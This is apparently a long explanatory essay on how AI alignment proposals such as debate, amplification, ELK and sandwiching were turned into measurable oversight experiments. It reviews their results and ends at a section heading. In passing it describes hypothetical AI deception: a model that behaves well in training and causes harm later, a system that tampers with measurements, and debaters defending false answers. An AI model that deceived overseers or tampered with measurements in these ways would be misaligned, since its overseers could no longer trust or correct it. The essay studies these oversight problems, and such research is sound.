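# Turning AI alignment proposals into machine-learning benchmarks, and whether measurement revived them

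## The original proposals and what a benchmark requires

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. For language models, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This method depends on the quality of the ratings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are honest.

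Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a model reliably with a method that still works once the model is better at the task than its supervisor. Waiting for results seldom solves this problem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of economic policy. People can judge a policy by economic growth in the following years, but a system that had to learn from such feedback would learn very slowly. A quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, can be misleading because a system can raise it by keeping up false appearances.

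Between 2018 and 2022 researchers made several proposals for supervising such systems, which existed mainly as arguments, thought experiments and toy demonstrations. Between 2022 and 2024 researchers turned some of them into tasks with a dataset and a score, and interest in them revived. It is unclear whether interest revived because the proposals could now be scored or because language models had become good enough to test them on.

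### Four proposals and their early evidence

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published iterated amplification in October 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer on its own, and the process repeats with the improved model. The experiments used five small algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program to do the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, they did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

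Debate is a few months older. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, until a human judge names the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The paper supported it with a mathematical analogy from complexity theory, where a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder questions by hearing a debate than by checking an answer directly. The only other support was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits and some informal games between people. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described further work in two posts, from February and December 2020, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites. The December post concerns "obfuscated arguments", which are so large that an honest debater cannot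 find the flaw in them.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a plan would replace the diamond with a fake, the model must represent that fact internally to predict the footage, and the problem is to train it to report the fact even when the footage looks fine. The paper deliberately includes no experiments. Instead, one researcher plays a "builder" who proposes a training strategy, and another plays a "breaker" who describes a case in which it would fail. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the strategy. Christiano, Cotra and Xu chose this method because they feared that a strategy that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards,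 leaving too little time to find another.

Process supervision means giving feedback on each step of a system's reasoning, while outcome supervision means giving feedback only on the final result. The research organization Ought argued for process supervision in *The spectrum* (April 2022). The idea is older, and according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky got it mainly from Christiano. Ought gave two reasons to prefer it. First, long-range forecasts and policy decisions don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. Second, a system that nobody grades on outcomes has no outcome measure to game. Ought's evidence consisted of examples, such as the engineers who expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although they had never watched a similar telescope unfold.

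The proposals overlap a good deal. Process supervision needs a way to break long tasks into short ones, which is also central to amplification, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that many of the approaches on its list use the amplification framework. The proposals also lacked data. In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues still found many promising proposals but "relatively little empirical work to date". Burns and colleagues divided most earlier alignment research into two groups. The first was theory and toy problems that addressed the supervision problem directly. The second was experiments on existing models, where the problem hardly arose because people could still check the work.

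### What a benchmark consists of

Benchmarks are machine learning's standard way of turning a vague aim into a problem that people can work on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded years of work on problems such as translation and object recognition but could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it replaced these broad aims with narrow problems, published data for building systems, and tested the systems on data their builders had not seen.

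Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark of this kind as having four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, and the score is the share of test images named correctly, now about 99.87% for the best methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods. Interpreting a score also requires a baseline and a ceiling. For MNIST, the baseline is the roughly 10% that guessing achieves, and the ceiling is 100%.

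The test error of a system *f* is the average of ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) over all test items, where *x*ᵢ is an item, *y*ᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. Computing it requires *y*ᵢ, which nobody has in a supervision problem. If no one can check an answer, no one can score it or the supervisor who approved it. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues observe that a model trained on human judgments may learn to predict what a human would believe, which in training looks the same as honesty. Labels that record what really happened would help to separate the two, but people cannot supply them in the cases that matter.

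Ordinary benchmarks now face this difficulty too. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls it an existential problem that models are overtaking the people who evaluate them. Using models as judges does not solve this problem, because they favour their own output. When the model under test is as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for that bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito, Zhang and Ansari (2026) similarly argue that a benchmark is only as valid as the human judgment behind it, and that good judgment is scarce.

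*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is a partial exception. It considers questions too broad for any single expert to answer, but where each expert can rule out some wrong answer within their specialty. With enough of these "complementary" labels, one can get an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy without a full set of correct answers. The experts must still be right about the answers they rule out, so the method needs less ground truth, but still some.

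### Hiding the answers

Experiments became possible when researchers decided to simulate the supervisor's ignorance. Experimenters choose questions whose correct answers (the ground truth) they already know, and they withhold those answers from the supervisor, who is a person or a weaker model. The supervisor works with the AI system under the method being tested and reaches a verdict. The experimenters then compare the verdict with the correct answer.

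The idea of handicapping the supervisor is older than the benchmarks. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that existing systems were mostly weaker than humans, so there was no superior intellect to supervise. They proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that an advantage in knowledge would stand in for an advantage in reasoning. Later experimenters tried other handicaps. Bowman and colleagues used people who lacked the relevant expertise or the time to read a text, and barred them from any expert help until the final check. Burns and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

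Hidden answers can still influence how a method is developed. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the ground truth many times during development, so they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks. People supervising a system that surpassed them would not have this feedback, which is why Bowman and colleagues aim for methods that succeed on the first attempt. A more basic concern, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues allow, is that methods that do well in these experiments may do so only in domains where ground truth exists. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Experiments with hidden answers cannot test the crucial assumption here, which is that a method that works when somebody knows the answer also works when nobody does.

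### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap

With the answers in hand, experimenters can measure three things. The floor is the result without the method, usually that of the weak supervisor alone. The ceiling is the result when ground truth is freely available. The method's own result normally falls between them, and the natural summary is the share of the distance that it covers:

gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

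Burns and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap recovered (PGR) when the result comes from a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses errors instead of accuracies, which reverses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator and so leaves the value unchanged.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a test with the DeepSeek-Math model. The weak model was right 11.4% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 16.8%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 19.6%. The method therefore closed 5.4 points of the 8.2-point gap, or about 66%.

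That figure doesn't measure overall accuracy. A method that closed the whole gap here would still be wrong four times out of five. The figure also depends heavily on the ceiling. If the strong model had reached 25% with correct labels, the same 16.8% would have closed only 40% of the gap. The ceiling is the score of another trained model, so a method can exceed it. A more elaborate method in the same tests reached 21.8%, closing 127% of the gap.

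The obvious floor for debate, an unaided judge, is also open to dispute. It is too low if the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, because almost any conversation between them will then help the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject the judge's accuracy as a measure. A judge who believed whatever the AI system chose to assert would be highly accurate on easy questions, where current models mostly choose the truth, although no oversight had taken place. Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much better a system fares by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge assigns to the system's answer in the two cases. It is about 0.29 if the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, and zero if the judge believes everything.

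### Two explanations and four dates

According to the measurability explanation, a usable score brought researchers back to the old proposals. The field's habits make this plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the "iron rule" of machine learning that a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous result on a benchmark. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argue that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the choice of tasks strongly affects which methods perform best. A score can also allow AI agents to do the research in place of humans. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training because it is "outcome-gradable", and the agents closed far more of the performance gap than the human-tuned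 methods had.

The capability explanation is that researchers returned to the proposals because language models had become good enough to test them. The best early evidence for this comes from the proposals' originators. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language but used images because dialogue systems were still far from human performance. The amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues likewise expected that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model to imitate the human's part. Neither explanation fits the ELK report as well, because the report avoided experiments on principle.

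The explanations imply different orders of events. If measurability was decisive, wider work should begin soon after a usable score appears, however long capable models have existed, and a proposal without a score should stay idle even when models are ready for it. If capability was decisive, a score that arrives before capable models should attract few people, and proposals should revive once the models are good enough, with or without a score. But some scores cannot be produced without capable models. For example, an experiment in which laypeople supervise a model that knows more than they do cannot start until such a model exists. In such cases, the argument has to rest more on the length of the delays than on their order.

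Four dates allow a test of these predictions on any one proposal:

- **Proposal:** the first full public statement, which for debate is May 2018, for amplification October 2018, for ELK December 2021 and for process supervision April 2022.
- **First sufficiently capable model:** the first model able to play the part that the proposal gives it. Debate in ordinary language needs a model that can argue in prose, whereas Burns and colleagues could use any pair of models of unequal strength.
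- **First usable score:** the first dataset, scoring rule and set of reference results on which other people could compare methods.
- **Wider uptake:** the point at which groups other than the originators publish results of their own. This is the loosest of the dates, since a citation is not yet an experiment.

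## Sandwiching: non-experts supervising a model that knows more

In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching, the best-known form of hiding the answers from a supervisor. Researchers choose a task at which an existing model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to do the task as well as it could with the more capable group supervising.

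Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. Its training data contained far more text about symptoms and remedies than strangers on Reddit or Facebook had read, so it could probably give a sick person better advice than they could. But OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, and it often continued a question about an illness the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who knew less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had. She called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning better at some task than a particular group of people, though not better than everyone.

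Cotra sketched similar projects in programming and translation. Software engineers would first train a model with their own examples and feedback, and then people who could not program would try to match the result. For translation, the second group would know only one of the two languages and have at most a dictionary for the other. Cotra expected the non-experts to need help, perhaps from models trained to explain technical terms, or from a way of splitting the problem among many people, as in amplification. The experts were not allowed to help, because if a doctor's answers entered the training data, the experiment would show only that doctors can train a model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the proposal, predicted that many readers would miss this rule, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed it more.

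Cotra mainly argued that people will eventually have to supervise models that surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything, and that they should practise on the closest thing available. They would learn things like which judges to hire and how to train them, and might find out whether proposals like amplification worked. She also thought the field could grow quickly, because funders and reviewers could judge a paper's progress more easily than in conceptual research, and a good software engineer could retrain for the work in 6 to 12 months. Since every new model brought new tasks, the field might absorb a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. As a secondary benefit, its results would impress machine-learning researchers by conventional standards, which could help the careers and influence of people worried about long-term risk. Much of her case anticipated the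 measurability explanation, though she made it as someone who wanted the field to grow.

Cotra's proposal also supports the capability explanation. She wrote that this kind of work had only just become possible, and mostly inside industry laboratories. Until about 2019, researchers had no access to models that could beat people at tasks without a clear-cut score, such as giving advice, and most alignment researchers had settled on their agendas before then. The nearest precedent was from 2020, when OpenAI used human ratings to train a model to summarize Reddit posts better than the posters had, but the raters could judge those summaries without much difficulty. Cotra warned that her more ambitious projects might have to wait a couple of years for models that could help their supervisors.

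### Objections from other researchers

Wentworth's broader worry was that training on human ratings produces whatever looks good to the raters. He expected any project that measured success purely by human feedback to be useless or even harmful, and he feared that such projects would produce the most impressive demonstrations. He made an exception for sandwiching, because experts not involved in the training would catch the errors. But he put an 80% probability on nobody solving sandwiching in a general way without major conceptual progress. He compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but after centuries of practice the pair still does worse than an owner who also knows the law. Cotra replied that attempts at sandwiching might themselves lead to the conceptual progress. She added that so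 few people had tried it that nobody knew whether the problem was easy or very hard.

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, commented on a draft. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, cautiously welcomed the idea but thought that success at sandwiching might depend on conditions that would not last. The model cannot yet represent human psychology in detail, training puts only modest pressure on it to find answers that please people, and people test it in situations much like those it was trained on. All three conditions could fail with a far more capable system. He would also have preferred research that looked for medical knowledge inside the model to research that shaped its behaviour from outside.

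Evan Hubinger thought getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would take a lot of engineering that had nothing to do with alignment. He suggested working directly on making the model answer honestly. Cotra feared that a call for honesty would lead people to correct errors they could already see. She wanted them to work on tasks where the model knew more than they did. To her, a useful model was mainly a sign that the researchers had picked a hard enough task. Hubinger accepted the point about visible errors but still expected researchers to waste effort on product engineering.

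Cotra raised the objection that sandwiching does not test for treachery. A model might behave well in training because it recognizes that it is in training, then cause harm once it has the chance. She conceded that her projects were weak on this point, but argued that no equally practical line of research addressed the problem directly, that milder forms of treachery would probably appear first and could be studied, and that much of the danger came from more ordinary failures. These arguments may justify the research, but sandwiching still does not test for treachery, because the experts compare answers, and a model waiting for a chance to cause harm gives the same answers as an honest one.

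The method also depends on experts whose judgment everybody accepts. Charlie Steiner, another reader, pointed out that on a question like abortion the raters and the supposed experts may disagree without either being mistaken. A difference between the two groups would then not show how good the supervision was. Sandwiching therefore suits tasks with agreed answers, and the first experiment used multiple-choice questions.

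### The 2022 experiment

Twenty months after Cotra's proposal, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, still described sandwiching as untested. They first turned it into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to align the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the model and compare it with one aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any method of that type works and, if none does, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures could do.

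The procedure needs a way to tell a misaligned model from an incapable one. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some extra training or a few worked examples, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked to do the task.

They then relaxed the design in two ways. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it, and they used stored answers instead of experts. These changes made the experiment much cheaper but also removed the comparison with a model that experts had aligned. Without that comparison, the experiment could not measure exactly how well the non-experts could have done.

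The first task used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions taken mostly from school, university and professional practice exams. The second used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

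Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues collected answers to 100 questions with the model's help and then to a separate 100 without it. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against an average of 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. The researchers excluded both from the results because someone who already outperforms the model does not count as a non-expert. The table gives accuracy for the remaining four in each group. The "best automatic method" had the model write 20 lines of reasoning and answer from the one a scoring model rated highest.

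| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided performance and estimated expert performance on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. If the gap is measured from the best automatic method instead, the figures fall to 40% and 37%. The expert figure for the exam questions is a guess, since no panel of experts had taken the test.

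With only four people per task, the experiment supports little more than the claim that the assistant helped. The choice of questions adds uncertainty, because with only 100 of them, chance could move a score near 75% by up to eight points either way. The gains of 18 and 28 points over unaided people are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, but the lead of about ten points over the best automatic method is less secure. The results also leave out the two strongest people. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% and 57%, and the experiment might have shown that the assistant did not help some people at all.

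The experiment also departed from the original idea by showing participants the correct answer after each question. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But it meant they did not have to do the hardest part of the job, which is deciding without an answer key when a method has become reliable enough to use.

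With the model's help, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they lacked the knowledge to check them. The stated aim of sandwiching is justified confidence, and by that standard the chat method failed even though accuracy rose. The researchers had presented it as a simple baseline and did not consider it good enough for high-stakes use.

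### Where the improvement came from

The participants reported several techniques for questioning the model. On the exam questions, they asked for separate facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They also asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time to check whether its answers were consistent. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text. If these techniques produced the improvement, they might still be useful with better models.

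In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler cause. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's, which could explain much of the result. This fits the finding that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. But that finding isn't conclusive, because longer conversations may simply have gone with harder questions.

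Suppose that a person knows a share *k* of the answers, recognizes which ones, and guesses among four options on the rest. Unaided accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and the observed 57.2% implies that *k* is about 0.43. If the person instead accepts the model's answer to every question they do not know, and the model is right on a share *m* of those, accuracy becomes

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

With *m* at 57.2%, the model's own score when asked directly, this gives 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since real people have hunches as well as knowledge, and the gaps in their knowledge may overlap with the model's. Still, it shows that participants could have reached this score on the exam questions without any skill in supervising a model. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the observed 76.8%, so real checking may have contributed more there.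 In one transcript, the model gave an answer and, when asked, a passage to support it. The participant noticed that the passage supported a different option, though this still depended on reading it better than the model had.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger experiment designed to make outside knowledge less useful. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right. They also received the questioning techniques from the earlier study as guidelines.

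Unaided, participants were right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. With the model they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answer every time. This is the reverse of the 2022 result. The researchers also had the model write an argument for each option and showed both arguments to half the participants. Those participants did better on questions where the model was wrong, but not better overall. Offering a bonus for good questioning did not improve accuracy either.

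Questioning the model sometimes helped. In 72 conversations, participants got the right answer although the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. But these successes did not make up for the cases in which participants talked themselves out of a correct answer. Comparing participants with plain acceptance of the model's answers is a harder test than comparing them with unaided people. It is also a fairer one, since anyone with access to the model can accept its answers without questioning it.

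### When models overtake the experts

The formula above also shows why sandwiching becomes harder as models improve. The team's advantage over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With *k* at 0.43, the advantage is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, and about two points when it is right 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that people's advantage from knowing things the models don't shrinks as the models improve. In a review they cite of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems, teams tended to beat both the person and the system when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better.

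In March 2023, only four months after the sandwiching experiment appeared, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly. That was more than the 78% that four people using the older assistant had scored by pooling their answers.

Researchers tried to restore the gap with harder questions. In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They designed it partly for experiments on scalable oversight. Specialists answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored 39%, which put it between the two groups, as sandwiching requires.

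By the start of 2026, OpenAI and Google had both reported model scores above 90% on GPQA's most carefully selected subset, well above the specialists' scores. An experimenter can still withhold the answers and ask non-experts to supervise such a model, but this is no longer sandwiching, because no group of people outperforms the model on these questions. The experiment is also less informative, because accepting every answer already gives over 90% accuracy and leaves few errors for a better method to catch. When a model surpasses the specialists who wrote and checked the questions, some of its apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

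Cotra anticipated this stage and suggested giving both groups the best available assistance. For example, assisted analysts and assisted laypeople could each train a model to pick stocks better than any hedge-fund analyst. If the assistance worked, the two models should behave alike. Alternatively, researchers could train a reference model with hindsight about which stocks rose, and use it to check the others. Cotra thought real-world outcomes like these were acceptable for checking a method but dangerous to rely on in the long run, since a capable enough system could tamper with the measurements. Comparing assisted groups can also mislead, because two groups that depend on the same assistant can make the same mistake.

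### Replacing the people with models

Another way to keep the gap open is to weaken the supervisor. In 2022 Bowman suggested "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker language model replaces the non-expert. His main reason was speed. An experiment with people usually took several weeks to set up, and each question took a participant at least tens of minutes, while an experiment with models alone could finish in a few hours. In one of his proposed examples, a small model would judge a debate between two larger ones over exam questions. In another, a model that could read only a short text would question one that had read an entire long document. Researchers can also keep the gap as wide as they like, since a weaker model is always available.

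Bowman pointed out that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by accepting whatever the stronger one says, so the experimenters have to introduce a conflict artificially. Debate creates one by instructing one side to defend a wrong answer, which is one reason it suited such experiments, including later ones on QuALITY. A reader proposed a chess version in which a strong program advises a weak one but sometimes recommends a bad move, so that the experimenters control exactly how untrustworthy the adviser is. Weak-to-strong training also uses a small model as the supervisor, but the small model never queries the large one.

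Bowman expected that replacing human participants with small models would mean losing practice in working with people. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less strongly than when it was right. A small model may defer too much or too little for quite different reasons than a person does, so a method that corrects its errors may not correct a person's. Bowman planned to keep prioritising experiments with people and to use models for trying out ideas.

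Steiner had a different reservation. He was interested in the original proposal's problem of getting information about a person's goals into a more capable system, which a debate over a multiple-choice question avoids. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built their experiment around this problem in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their users want a website but cannot describe it in professional terms. The system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions, asks the user to choose or rank options at each point, and revises the remaining questions based on the answers. It then writes a requirements document from which programmers or an AI system would build the site.

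The hidden answer here is what the user wants. Zhou and colleagues had language models write detailed specifications of existing websites and treated these as the users' intentions. The score is the share of a specification's requirements that the final document includes. Over 37 cases, documents by OpenAI's GPT-5 included 67% of the requirements with the new method and 50% after ordinary conversation. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 55% and 36%, a relative gain of 54%. But Google's coding tool reached 46% without asking the user anything, and the new method's relative gain over that baseline is only 19%.

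In these tests, one language model played the user and another did the scoring. The only human supervisor was a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases, and the score rose as those conversations went on. The study is mostly artificial sandwiching with a small human trial. Using a user's wishes as the ground truth has a lasting advantage, since a model that surpasses every programmer still has to learn what a particular user wants. But recording someone's wishes is easier than checking a claim they cannot verify, which the health-advice example required.

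### Dates and delays

The proposal dates from March 2021, although Recchia and colleagues note that Irving and a co-author had anticipated the idea in 2019. Which model was first capable enough depends on the task. In 2020, GPT-3 had enough general knowledge for Cotra's example, but the first published experiment used an assistant that Anthropic had trained for helpful conversation and described in 2022. Bowman and colleagues published the first usable score in November 2022, with reference results for people, the model, and teams of the two. They relied mainly on MMLU, which had been available since 2020, before the proposal.

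Wider uptake is harder to date because it took two forms. Experiments that used people or models as less informed judges spread in 2023 and 2024, mostly as tests of debate. Close successors to the 2022 study, in which non-experts questioned a model in ordinary conversation, remained rare. Recchia and colleagues' study appeared in July 2025, 32 months after the score, and Zhou and colleagues followed in February 2026 with a study that had one human participant.

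The delay before the first experiment fits an explanation based on limited model capability better than one based on difficulty of measurement. Exam questions with answer keys were available throughout, while assistants that a layperson could usefully question were new in 2022 and largely confined to a few companies. Bowman, who was visiting Anthropic that year, named easy access to such models as the company's main advantage for this research. But capability was not the only obstacle. Many researchers at the time were using human feedback to train language models for other purposes, and few deliberately limited the supervisor's expertise.

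Neither explanation fits well with what happened after November 2022. The score existed and good chat models soon became available to anyone, yet few groups repeated the experiment with people. One likely reason is the weeks of preparation that Bowman described. Another is that each new model made the existing questions less suitable, so a group that spent a year preparing a study risked finding that its model no longer needed supervision on the task.

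## Debate: judging answers about a text the judge cannot read

A sandwiching question stops being useful once models outperform the experts on it. Most debate experiments avoided this problem by hiding a text from the judge, so the judge knows less than the debaters however good the models become. From 2022 to 2024, a series of studies used the same collection of stories and questions with different debaters and rules. Comparing them gives some idea of what made debate start to work.

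### Why lying should be harder

In the 2018 proposal, training rewards each debater only for winning. This should favour honesty if, as Irving and colleagues claim, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues on this one line of argument until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. If both debaters are strong, their choice of this line is evidence about the arguments they left out.

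The mathematical version shows more exactly why a lie should be hard to defend. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The judge can't count them but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 30 steps she is making a claim about a single number, which the judge tests. If her total is right, she can give correct counts at every step, and Bob has no error to point to.

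Let *H* stand for the judge's checking procedure and *q* for the question. If Alice presents evidence *x* and Bob doesn't reply, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which ask whether any evidence passes the check. If Bob can reply with *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which asks whether Alice has evidence that survives every reply. Each further round adds a quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

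This result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues doubted that people would always judge that step correctly, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Six months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) added that lying might be harder only where facts are easy to check, and that people might judge badly when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

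Irving and colleagues tested the claim on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-zero pixels. Two search programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. It recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels revealed in a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

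The honest program got credit for an image only if it could win nine separate games, one against each wrong digit. In each game, however, the liar had to name its digit before any pixel was shown. When the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not show false ones. Irving and colleagues thought debate needed some evidence that could not be faked, because debating the result of a coin toss, for example, is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

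### The first tests with stories

QuALITY, the reading test from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, made a similar game possible in ordinary language. Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues released it in December 2021. Its science-fiction stories are too long to fit into a debate, and because they are fiction, a judge rarely knows the answer from elsewhere. On the hardest questions, most people given 45 seconds with the story answered wrongly, while everyone who read it without a time limit answered correctly. Debate experiments keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

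In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with one argument for each side. They hired 14 writers to argue for an answer in up to 500 characters and support it with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, judges who had only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Their accuracy was 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The other questions showed the same pattern.

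The writers had worked independently, so neither argument exposed the other's weaknesses, which Parrish and colleagues thought might explain the failure. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired ten writers to add rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision.

One of their questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying away a group of people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the correct answer quotes the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer uses the same quotation, arguing that bounty hunters would typically want their captives undamaged.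 In the rebuttals, the writer attacking the correct answer quotes a line about rabbits in a snare to suggest that the masters are hunters. The writer attacking the wrong answer quotes the ship's explanation, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

A judge who can't read the story can't directly check that it never mentions bounty hunters, because no quotation can prove an absence. But if the story did mention them, the writer defending the answer that involves bounty hunters would surely have quoted the passage. The lack of such a quotation is evidence that the story doesn't mention them, and a single adviser could not have supplied that evidence.

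In this experiment the judges could also search the story themselves, and the exchange did not help them. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% after reading the arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Hiding the story

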